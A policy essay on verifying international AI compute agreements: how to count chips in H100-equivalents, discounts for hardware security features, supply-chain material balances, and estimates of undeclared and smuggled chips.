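Scoring each chip separately undercounts a fleet that combines chips with different strengths. Suppose chip A has twice the H100's TPP and half its bandwidth, and chip B has half its TPP and twice its bandwidth. Relative to the H100, the geometric mean of TPP and bandwidth is 1 for each chip, so a million of each count as 2 million H100-equivalents. If the verifier first adds up TPP and bandwidth across the fleet, each total is 2.5 million times that of one H100, and the geometric mean is 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The chip-by-chip total is a fifth lower.

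The error always goes in this direction. If P is a chip's TPP ratio and B its bandwidth ratio, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in algebra, gives:

sum of √(P × B) over all chips ≤ √(sum of P × sum of B)

The two sides are equal only if every chip has the same ratio of processing power to bandwidth. Otherwise, the left-hand side is smaller.

An owner can use this difference to get more work done by processing prompts on the A chips and generating text on the B chips. If a workload takes H100s equal time on the two tasks, a fleet of 2 million H100s would use a million for each. The A chips process prompts twice as fast as H100s and the B chips generate text twice as fast, so the mixed fleet would finish twice as much work and be worth 4 million H100s, provided that moving data between the two kinds of chip took little time. Even the fleet-wide figure of 2.5 million would then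 be too low, since it is correct only if every chip can use all its arithmetic and all its bandwidth at the same time. Specialised chips are a realistic prospect, since Nvidia announced one for processing long prompts, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025.

Separate caps on total TPP and total bandwidth would help, and negotiators would not have to agree on how to weight the two. But with both caps set at 2 million H100-equivalents, an owner could have 800,000 of each type of specialised chip. That fleet would still do 60% more of this workload than 2 million H100s.

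A stricter method counts each chip by the larger of its two ratios. Chips A and B would each count as 2, which gives the right total of 4 million. The H20 would count as 1.19 and the H200 as 1.43, and a chip without external memory would still count for its TPP. This method assumes that owners use each chip for what it does best. It would overcount the chips of an owner who trained models on H20s, but that owner could buy more suitable chips. Each chip model would also keep one fixed value, so countries could add up their chips and trade permits without recalculating a national formula. This seems the best of the simple options for a cap on all AI work, but it would be needlessly strict on chips like the H20 if the cap were aimed only at training.

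### Features that could earn a discount

A security credit reduces how much a chip counts toward the limit because somebody can check where the chip is or what it does. Four kinds of feature might qualify a chip for the credit.

Location attestation means a chip proves where it is. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists three approaches: satellite positioning, timed signals between the chip and a tracking site, and geofencing, which restricts what a chip can do outside set boundaries. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* considers timed signals most promising. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres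 from the server. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer.

That is accurate enough to show that a chip has not left the country, which is what export controls require. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents location checks mainly as a way for chip owners to show that they have not passed chips on to restricted buyers. Verifying a treaty is harder, because a party could cheat by moving chips between two sites in its own territory. An answer within two milliseconds would not distinguish a declared data centre from a hidden one 50 kilometres away. To tell buildings apart, inspectors would need their own server on the site and would have to measure delays in microseconds, so location attestation would supplement an inspection rather than replace it.

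A tamper-evident enclosure is a sealed case that shows visible or electronic signs if somebody opens it. It could hold a chip, a server or the equipment that monitors them. The seal doesn't prevent anyone from removing the contents, so its value depends on how soon somebody inspects it. If inspections were annual, an owner who opened the case the day after one would have almost a year before the next. Data centres constantly repair and replace equipment, so the parties would also need a procedure for opening seals legitimately.

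With remote authorisation, a chip stops working or slows down unless it regularly receives permission. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* includes a version called offline licensing as one way to enforce limits on where chips are and who uses them. A licence might last a month, after which a stolen chip would be of little use. Unlike a location check, this removes the benefit of diversion as well as revealing it. But whoever issues the licences can also switch off chips that are being used legally.

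Under Plan A, rivals would have that power over data centres if the deal collapsed. There is political resistance to this in the US. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends a US bill on location checks, says that the bill forbids kill switches and quotes Nvidia's demand for chips without them. But the passage it quotes from the bill says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* mechanisms such as a kill switch or geofencing. On either reading, the bill would not provide remote authorisation for a treaty.

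Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious of the four. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, proposed adding mechanisms to AI chips that could verify compliance with an international agreement, and enforce some of its rules automatically, without exposing the owner's data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a design in which a separate "guarantee processor" works with the AI chip inside a secure enclosure. One example guarantee counts the operations that many chips perform together, which would suit a limit on training runs. The design also includes a process for updating the guarantees, so the parties could change the rules without replacing the hardware.

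### Deriving the credit

Suppose the only purpose of the cap is to limit the compute that a country could divert to a secret project. What matters is then each chip's processing power multiplied by the chance that its owner could divert it unnoticed. Let *u* be that chance over a year for an ordinary chip and *s* the chance for a chip with a security feature. To keep the expected amount of diverted compute the same:

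count of a secured chip = ordinary count × (s ÷ u)

security credit = 1 − (s ÷ u)

If *u* is 10% and *s* is 2%, the secured chip counts as a fifth of an ordinary one and the credit is 80%. If better inspections cut *u* to 2.5% while *s* stayed at 2%, the credit would fall to 20%. These numbers, like the others in this calculation, are illustrative. The credit for the same feature is therefore larger where inspections are worse, so a country could increase its credit by giving inspectors less access. The treaty should prevent this by using one value of *u* for every country, based on the access that all parties have agreed to give.

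An 80% credit would be too generous for most agreements, because openly declared chips matter too. They speed up AI development, and their owner could seize them all in a breakout, an open break with the agreement in which the owner builds past its limits before others can respond. Let *a* be the share of the parties' concern that would remain even if no chip ever went missing. The credit becomes:

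security credit = (1 − a) × (1 − s ÷ u)

If *a* is one half, the credit in the first example falls from 80% to 40%. Under MIRI's halt, a location check would deserve hardly any credit, since knowing where a chip is doesn't stop anyone from training on it. Remote authorisation could deserve more because it might also work during a breakout, but only if the other side controlled the permission and the owner could not remove the mechanism.

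The weakest part of the calculation is *s*, because nobody has years of records showing how often owners of secured AI chips divert them. Suppose a seal would fail to reveal diversion 10% of the time and a location check 20%. If the failures are independent, both checks fail together 2% of the time. But if both depend on the same signing key, someone who obtained the key might defeat both, so the chance of both failing could be close to the chance of losing the key. Deliberate attacks by paid testers would give better evidence than multiplying guessed probabilities. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a testbed of this kind at the startup Lucid Computing. A government-funded team attacks monitored servers containing H100s, has authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

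### When one flaw affects every chip

The formula assumes that chips fail independently. If a million secured chips each have an independent 2% chance of unnoticed diversion, the expected loss is 20,000 chips, and the actual loss would almost certainly be within a few hundred of that. If there is instead a 2% chance that one design flaw exposes all of them, the expected loss is still 20,000, but the actual loss would be either zero or a million. A credit based on expected loss would be the same in both cases, even though a state planning for its own security would regard them very differently.

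In 2021, Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on its speed at mining cryptocurrency. It then accidentally released driver software that removed the limit in some configurations, without anyone having to open the card. Much more would be at stake with a treaty's security features, and the people trying to defeat them would be better funded.

The consequences for a cap can be large. With an 80% credit, a country allowed a million units could own 5 million H100s. If researchers then found a flaw that voided the credit, those chips would count in full, and the country would be at five times its limit without having bought anything. The smallest credit that causes trouble depends on how much excess the parties could tolerate. If that excess is a fraction *T* of the cap, then:

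largest safe credit = T ÷ (1 + T)

A tolerance of 25% allows a credit of 20%, and a tolerance of 10% allows only 9%. Using several unrelated designs would also help. If a country has a 20% credit on all its chips and divides the chips equally among four designs, a flaw in one design would put it 6.25% over the cap instead of 25%. The designs would have to differ in their keys, software and suppliers, since four models with the same security processor could fail together.

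Secret flaws are worse, because a government that discovered a weakness in its own chips would gain by saying nothing and keeping the discount. Each side would also distrust features designed by the other's companies, so the US would hesitate to rely on security processors from Huawei, and China on those from Nvidia. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that avoids the need for chips that both sides trust. Taps on the network cables record traffic, and inspectors later check random samples of the records in an isolated facility. The design does not rely on seals, signing keys or physical fingerprints of chips as the only defence against tampering, so an attacker would have to defeat several layers. However, a tap on a declared network cannot reveal a chip that has already left the site.

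The parties must therefore be able to withdraw a security credit when the feature fails, even though a chip's ratings for processing power and bandwidth can stay fixed for its lifetime. A separate ceiling on the total before credits would limit the damage, and a fixed period to repair the feature or switch off the excess chips would keep a technical failure from immediately becoming a treaty crisis. Plan A's approach of placing chips in licensed and audited sites suggests a simpler option, requiring the features everywhere and giving no credit. The main argument for a credit is that it would reward owners who adopted good features before the treaty made them compulsory.

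### How soon the features could be ready

Timed location checks are the closest to being ready. According to rebuilding.tech, companies could introduce them quickly, using functions already in advanced chips, whereas secure versions of some other mechanisms may need years of research. It recommends that export officials stagger their deadlines accordingly. Simple seals are available now, but an enclosure that protects a working AI server against a government is much harder to engineer. Remote authorisation needs secure storage for keys and a way to prevent owners from restoring old permissions. Full FlexHEGs would take longest, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also considers software and firmware changes and additions to existing hardware, which could come sooner.

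The time needed depends mostly on which part of the product has to change, and the figures here are rough engineering estimates. A company might write and test new firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's basic functions, in a few months. Owners could then install it on chips they already have. A new circuit board might take six months to a year to design, test and bring into production. A change to the die, the piece of silicon itself, would not affect chips already sold. It could take two or three years if it had to wait for a new chip design, and manufacturing alone takes several months.

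Fast growth in the number of chips makes the wait for new dies less serious. Suppose every new chip has the feature from a certain date and owners retire none of the old ones. If the stock doubles each year, 50% of all chips have the feature after one year and 75% after two. If it quadruples each year, the shares are 75% and 94%. But an owner who wanted to hide chips would choose the old ones, so those would need seals, cameras or network taps for as long as they were useful.

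Equipment outside the chip could be used during this period because it needs no new silicon. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that uses network taps on a rack of H200s to check the chips' work by repeating some of it. It is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a server's memory. The monitoring technology for Plan A, which Alexander expects to take one or two years, would also be installed in existing data centres. A credit of zero is the safest starting value until such systems have survived attacks by people who want them to fail.

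## Counting chips from the factory to the data centre

Once the parties have agreed on a value for each chip model, a verifier still has to find out how many chips of each model a country has. The method resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. Inspectors establish an opening stock, add arrivals, subtract departures and compare the result with what is actually there. This is called a material balance:

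expected stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified destruction

Suppose a country declares 5 million chips at the start of a year. It then gains 2 million new ones, exports 50,000 and destroys 150,000 under supervision, so it should have 6.8 million. If inspectors find 6.77 million, 30,000 are unaccounted for. That is less than half a percent of the stock, but a hidden cluster of just 1,000 chips could reach the threshold for MIRI's training ban in about 12 days with 8-bit numbers.

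### The opening declaration

Under the MIRI agreement, each country has 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues want the register to list the location, type and number of the chips, any serial numbers, and the links between the chips. Each country must update it at least every 90 days.

A register of clusters leaves out chips in warehouses, repair shops and factories, so it is an incomplete opening stock. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a chip on a disc of silicon called a wafer, which is later cut into separate dies. If processing a wafer takes three months and a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, it has 30,000 wafers in process at any time, with room for almost 1.9 million dies the size of an H100's. Finished dies are small and easy to store, so a country could leave them out of its declaration and later turn them into working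 chips at an unmonitored plant. The declaration should therefore include wafers in process, stored dies, memory and unsold chips.

All the figures should also refer to the same date. Otherwise an owner could move chips between sites during the count and declare them twice or not at all. A common date is difficult under the timetable that Scher and colleagues suggest, because it starts with the largest clusters. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would follow in the second year, which doesn't fit the 120 days in the treaty text.

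Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could break the training limits soonest. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages gives a country more opportunity to hide chips. Each country could reduce this risk by declaring on the first day how many chips of each model it has, and giving their locations later. Inspectors could then compare the chips at each new batch of sites with totals that the country could no longer change.

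### Why chips sold earlier are the hardest part

The material balance cannot reveal a chip that was missing from the opening declaration. Suppose a country hides 200,000 chips before the first count. The expected stock is then 200,000 too low, but so is the number inspectors find at declared sites. The two figures will agree every year as long as the chips stay hidden. Inspectors can correct the error only with evidence from outside the declaration.

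The best outside evidence comes from records of what manufacturers made and who bought it. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip designers, server builders and distributors. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. If a company made 3 million chips of one model, and its country's declarations and known exports account for 2.8 million, inspectors can ask where the other 200,000 went.

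*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Chips are harder to trace to a building than to an owner, and Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15% of them. It looked only at large sites and used only public sources, so governments with legal powers should do much better.

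Estimates of China's share differ widely, so the starting count is uncertain. The 1.12 million chips are under 6% of the 20.2 million total, whereas MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's summary of data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives China about 15% of frontier AI compute and the US about 75%. If 15% applied to the chip total, China would have about 3 million. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, but a gap of nearly 2 million chips is too large to settle by asking one government for its figures.

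Sales records also become less useful with each resale. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe the usual routes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Some customers buy from designers such as Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell or Lenovo, and others from resellers, which a few large distributors supply. Many small resellers operate around the world, and US law generally holds Nvidia or a server builder responsible for a reseller's later sales only if the company knew that the reseller planned to divert the chips. Few sellers have therefore had a strong reason to record where their chips ended up.

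Some of the chips also crossed borders illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Perhaps neither government knows the true figure, so an honest Chinese declaration could still be wrong by hundreds of thousands of chips. Authorities could offer to buy unregistered chips or house them in a monitored centre while their owners kept using them remotely. That would help with chips held by companies and individuals, but not with a state that was hiding them.

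The problem shrinks as the old chips wear out or become a smaller part of the stock, which would happen quickly if Plan A allowed fourfold annual growth. Under MIRI's halt, production might do little more than replace old chips, so that agreement would have to rely on the uncertain opening count for longest, even though it can least tolerate a hidden cluster.

### The supply chain for new chips

New chips are much easier to follow, because a few companies control most of the important steps.

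| Stage | Main companies now | What inspectors can count | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML is the only maker of the most advanced type | Machines | Check each machine's location and any sale or move |
| Logic fabs | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced logic chips; SMIC in China | Wafers and tested dies | Compare wafer records with test results and scrap |
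| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Finished memory stacks | Record every delivery and its buyer |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC has the dominant share | Finished packages | Register each package and keep the failed ones |
| Server assembly | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte, HPE and others | Packages in each server | Match the serial numbers of packages and servers |
| Data centres | Tens of thousands, few of which hold AI chips | Installed servers | Check serial numbers and test that the chips work |

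Chip design is also concentrated, with Nvidia holding more than 80% of the market for AI accelerators, according to MUFG. But designers send out files, so inspectors, who need to count physical objects, start with the machines that make the chips.

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. They are large, and ASML has to install and service them, so a list of their locations should be fairly reliable. The list gives only an upper limit on AI chip production, because the same machines can print chips for phones. It is mainly useful for showing whether a country is preparing to make many more AI chips. The MIRI draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips, because a country that leaves the agreement can keep getting chips from its factories for many years. Member states can normally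 trade chips under supervision, but the US and China must both approve each transfer of equipment.

Inspectors at the chip factory would record how many wafers of each design go in and come out. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which probably runs at only two or three factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of factories making cutting-edge AI chips at fewer than 20. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips because AI chips have many circuits for matrix multiplication and connections to large amounts of fast memory.

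They would also have to check who the customer is. In 2024 TSMC suspended shipments to the Chinese designer Sophgo after a chip matching its order turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Most of TSMC's advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which complicates any treaty that China signs. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

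High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies. A packaging plant mounts several of these stacks beside the logic die, which does the arithmetic, and connects them to form the package that most people call an AI chip. A server builder then mounts the packages on boards and installs the boards in servers. Every stage from packaging onwards handles whole, testable objects that can carry their own serial numbers.

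#### China's separate chain

EUV controls are little help in estimating China's own production, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with an older, far more common type of lithography machine. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has reported that China still can't make frontier AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it wants. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, and the figure is now old.

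The analyst Kyle Chan told the committee in 2026 that China is aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. This would make verification harder even if China's chip output remains modest. Today inspectors can use a Korean memory maker's records to check a packaging plant in Taiwan, and neither company answers to Washington or Beijing. If one country makes the logic, memory and packages, all the records come from companies under the same government, which could make them agree. American inspectors would need to watch the Chinese packaging plants directly, and China would reasonably ask for the same access to a complete American supply chain.

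### Wafers, yields and packages

It may seem simpler to count wafers and work out how many chips they produced. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ π(d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and the H100's die of 814 square millimetres, the formula gives 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63. A fab that finishes 10,000 of these wafers a month produces about 630,000 dies.

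Only some of the dies work. The share that does, called the yield, depends on how many defects land on each die. If the fab's true yield is 65% and it reports 60%, it can hide 31,500 good dies a month. Over a year that is 378,000, nearly twice Kessler's estimate for Huawei. To keep the error below 1,000 dies a month, inspectors would have to know the yield to within 0.16 percentage points.

They are unlikely to know the yield that well. In the simplest model, in which any defect ruins a die, the yield is *e* to the power of −(*A* × *D*), where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.10 defects per square centimetre, 44% of these large dies would work. With 0.09, 48% would, which adds about 24,000 good dies a month in the same example. Yields normally change by more than this as engineers improve a process.

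Companies also decide partly on commercial grounds which dies count as working. Designers include spare circuits so that a company can switch off a faulty part and sell the rest. A die that fails the test for one product may pass the test for a slower one, and an owner with a secret project could use dies that no customer would buy. Inspectors who relied on yields would have to audit the company's tests as well as its wafers.

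Inspectors should therefore mainly count finished packages, because they can register, test and track each one without having to estimate yield. They should X-ray a sample to confirm what is inside, since some designs contain two logic dies and the number of memory stacks varies.

Inspectors can check the number of packages against memory deliveries. An H100 has five working HBM stacks. If the plant in the example declares 378,000 packages, which is 60% of 630,000, it should have used 1.89 million stacks. The 31,500 packages it could hide with the higher yield would need another 157,500 stacks. After adjusting for the month's change in inventory, inspectors would find that the plant had received 8% more stacks than its declared packages required.

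Packages can also fail after the memory is attached. If 1% of them did, the plant would lose about 3,800 packages a month and the 19,000 memory stacks in them. The plant could hide chips by reporting a false failure rate, much as it could by reporting a false yield, though on a smaller scale. Inspectors should require the plant to keep every failed package until they have counted it and watched it being destroyed.

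The check is weaker for chips that don't use HBM, and for a country with an undeclared memory factory or a large stockpile from before the agreement. Wafer records are still useful in those cases. Inspectors would have reason to question a fab that processed twice as many wafers as its declared packages required, even without knowing its exact yield.

### From the factory gate to the rack

Portal monitoring, the permanent inspection of everything that leaves a factory gate, has a precedent in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. For thirteen years, inspectors could wait outside designated missile factories, weigh vehicles and X-ray some of them. They only had to examine vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A thousand bare AI packages would fit in a large suitcase, so inspectors at a packaging plant would need to control small parcels as well. Registering packages at the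 final test bench, before they reach the gate, would be better.

Chips need a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held each one from the packaging plant until its installation. The plant would seal each shipment and enter its serial numbers in a register. Each company that received the shipment would check the seal and serial numbers and take responsibility for it. If a box arrived with 96 packages instead of 100, inspectors would know which leg of the journey to investigate.

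The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips and approval from its technical body, and inspectors may watch the move. This is manageable for a shipment of thousands of servers but would be a nuisance for a data centre replacing one broken part. A sensible exception would let each site keep a declared pool of spares, which technicians could use immediately and report afterwards. The broken chips would stay on site until somebody collected them under the normal rules.

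Commercial documents can help track chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose comparing the licence, invoice and purchase order for a random sample of chips with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. They rate the effectiveness of these checks as low, because companies can forge papers or hide behind complicated ownership. Documents are useful mainly when they come from businesses with no shared interest in lying, such as a memory maker, an airline and a customer.

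*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests adding customs data, which could reveal imports far above what a country's declared sites need. It cites the US Blue Lantern programme for defence exports, in which officials check transactions before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. But customs records don't cover chips that a country makes and uses itself, or chips it already had.

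#### Installation

When the servers arrive, inspectors need to confirm that the right chips are in the right racks. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the owner provide an inventory, a plan of the racks and the names of its representatives in advance, and that inspectors then check serial numbers on a random sample. US export records are a poor substitute for the inventory because they list everything a buyer has received, not what is at a site now.

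A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence that a chip is present, because the sticker can be put on a fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators put manufacturers' labels and serial numbers on server replicas that didn't work, which stood in for machines they had already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

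Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check credentials, look for tampering and confirm that the equipment operates. A stronger test would be to give randomly selected chips a calculation whose answer and normal running time the inspectors already know. An empty shell would fail, and a weaker chip would take too long. Some chips, including H100s, also have a secret key that can identify them electronically. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that the key would be secure against a well-funded state.

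Owners could still swap chips after the inspectors had left, though cameras and seals would make this harder. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which the verifier asks for particular chips back at short notice. An owner who had moved them to a secret site would have to retrieve them in time. Avellar and Grunewald think this method is likely to be highly effective, but nobody has yet used it to enforce export controls.

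### Resale and destruction

The safest rule for resale is to keep the registered owner responsible until the next owner accepts the chips and the register is updated. Plan A goes further than current law in most countries by requiring government permission for each resale, as Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This requirement would close the main gap in the records of older chips.

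MIRI's draft has looser rules for small sales. Countries must make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, but they don't have to register every chip, because Scher and colleagues expect the search for clusters to leave few chips unaccounted for. That may be too optimistic. A thousand owners with 16 H100s each would hold 16,000 in total without any of them exceeding the limit, and a buyer could collect them gradually. New packages would already be in the register when they left the factory, so keeping them there after a small sale would take little extra work.

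Destruction needs as much care, because every chip that an owner reports as destroyed reduces the expected stock. If a country retired 500,000 chips in a year and 2% of the reports were false, the records would omit 10,000 working chips. Scher and colleagues therefore count broken and surplus chips as functional until inspectors have supervised and certified their destruction. The draft also bans salvaging parts without permission. This protects the memory check too, because salvaged memory could otherwise go into undeclared packages.

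### Three ways to organise the count

The MIRI articles cover production most thoroughly. Inspectors follow memory and logic chips through packaging, testing and assembly, and any plant they can't monitor must stop making AI chips. The US and China may also limit annual production to replacement and modest growth, so that neither can build up a stockpile before leaving the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten found that six of eight proposals for AI agreements include production tracking, but only three list inspections of chip factories. Without such inspections, a chip register depends on the factories' own figures for how many chips it should contain.

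*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes site inspections in which inspectors check a random sample of chips against a register of chips and their owners. It estimates that states could set up the register in less than a year, while the alternative, secure location attestation, is at least two years away. Both approaches require supervision of the supply chain. Inspectors who rely on site visits must stop chips from leaving the factories unrecorded, while those who rely on attestation must make sure that every chip has the right mechanism and no built-in way around it.

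Plan A looks more like ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, large customers and data centres register with their own government and accept inspections. This covers ownership and resale well, and existing agencies could probably run much of it. But in an arms-control agreement, the government itself may cheat. A Chinese regulator could record Huawei's other customers accurately but leave out a military site, and an American regulator could make a similar omission. The other country's auditors therefore need raw counts from the packaging plants and supplier records from third countries, in addition to access to the national register.

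The best design would combine the MIRI draft's coverage of factories with Plan A's registration of owners. Inspections could start immediately, with remote tracking added once it has withstood serious attacks. If production monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would fall back on banning new AI chips. Inspectors would then only have to check that the plants were making something else, but everyone would lose the benefits of more chips for permitted uses.

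### The surveillance objection

Critics of Plan A have called this sort of regulation an Orwellian dystopia and a global panopticon. Governments would know where every important AI chip was, who owned it and when it moved. The critics worry that enforcement would give governments a reason to expand their powers, even if the original rules applied only to large companies.

Alexander replies that the US already regulates medicines such as Xanax and Adderall in a similar way. Manufacturers register and accept inspections, pharmacies must meet security rules, and each sale to a patient goes into a database that doctors can check. The system causes paperwork and sometimes severe shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and most people who don't use these medicines hardly notice the rules. He expects chip regulation to raise prices by perhaps a few percent and make the industry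 one of the more annoying ones to do business in.

The medicines comparison understates Alexander's case in one respect, because tracking medicines involves a record of individual patients, while a chip register could cover only companies and data centres. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If consumer production were on course to roughly double, Plan A would consider capping these devices or redesigning them to be unsuitable for training AI.

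The comparison with drug regulation fits chip counting better than the rest of Plan A. Drug regulators don't give a rival country the power to switch off pharmacies, and Alexander accepts that the plan's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is a real loss of freedom. Someone could support a register of chips but reject both the ban and a shutdown power for a rival country.

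The objection is also stronger against searches for small clusters than against factory inspections. For clusters of 100 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic authorities combine mandatory reporting with sting operations and black-market monitoring. These powers would apply well beyond a few large companies. Allowing 100 unmonitored H100s instead of 16 would reduce the need for these powers, but by Scher and colleagues' figures, an owner could then reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about four months instead of two years.

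## Estimating undeclared chips and settling discrepancies

A material balance cannot reveal chips that were missing from the opening declaration, so a verifier has to estimate their number from evidence the declaring government doesn't control, such as sales figures, satellite images and reports from insiders. Most of this evidence is too imprecise to reveal a cluster of a thousand chips, but inspectors can combine it to decide where to look.

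### World production

Sales figures provide the broadest check. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI chips among the different models, then uses estimated prices to work out how many chips the company shipped. For example, if Nvidia earned $30 billion in a quarter from chips that cost $30,000 on average, it would have shipped 1 million, but at an average price of $27,000 it would have shipped 1.11 million. Epoch AI compares its results with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. This comparison is useful, although the revenue and shipment figures both come from Nvidia.

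The world's stock of AI chips was probably about 20 to 22 million H100-equivalents around the start of 2026, and it has grown since. In April Epoch AI described 1 million H100-equivalents as around 5% of its cumulative total, which implies 20 million. Later that month, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equated 660,000 with roughly 3% of the stock at the end of 2025, which implies 22 million. An error of 10% in these totals would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, so a verifier could use them to detect that a country had left a large part of its stock undeclared, but not to detect a thousand missing chips.

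An estimate of chip supply can be checked against an estimate of demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China could have obtained through every channel, while a companion article estimates how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The two methods are likely to go wrong for different reasons, so comparing them can reveal errors. However, the demand estimate would miss chips that sit in a warehouse or run a secret project, because they don't support any public model.

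### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best-documented way that chips have disappeared from official records. According to Epoch AI, indictments and press investigations had alleged by the end of 2025 that about 157,000 chips were diverted, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. The alleged Super Micro scheme and the Megaspeed case account for almost 90% of that compute. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

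Epoch AI estimates the full amount in two ways. The first is to scale up the known cases to account for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found between 10% and 80% of the total, with a median of 25%, a guess that draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If every allegation were true and every chip reached China, the known cases would amount to 282,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a total of 2.8 million at a detection rate of 10% and 350,000 at 80%. After allowing for false allegations and failed deliveries, Epoch AI gets a median estimate of 530,000.

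The other estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers (an estimated 38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (anywhere from about 200 to 12,000), then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

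The combined range is narrower than either separate range because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models, so high errors in one partly cancel low errors in the other. The actual errors may cancel less, because both models rely on press reports and several of the same smugglers appear in the evidence for both. The combined range should therefore probably be wider.

Other estimates are similar, but they confirm less than they seem to because they share a source. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. But Epoch AI modelled its estimate of the black market on CNAS's, and a ChinaTalk analyst who arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents in total also started from the CNAS figure. A mistake in the CNAS estimate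 could therefore affect all three.

These figures help estimate how much compute an honest Chinese declaration would report. The alleged cases equal about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from legal sources. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggling gives a total of 1.4 to 2.7 million at the end of 2025. A declaration anywhere in that range could be honest, and allowing for errors in the legal figure would widen the range. Estimates may also become less accurate under a treaty. Reselling controlled chips is currently legal in China, so sellers advertise and talk to journalists. They would do much less of both if the treaty made reselling illegal there.

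### Buildings, power and heat

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so a large one needs a large power supply and a lot of cooling equipment. An H100 uses up to about 700 watts, or perhaps 1.3 kilowatts with its share of the server, network and cooling. The table works through an example using that figure. The training times assume 8-bit numbers at half of peak speed, and the last column is a rough judgement.

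| H100s at the site | Power | Time to reach MIRI's ban at 10²⁴ operations | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 kW | 4 months | Purchases, or talk among staff |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 12 days | High electricity use for the type of building |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 28 hours | A new grid connection and large chillers |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 hours | A substation, heavy construction and a lot of heat |

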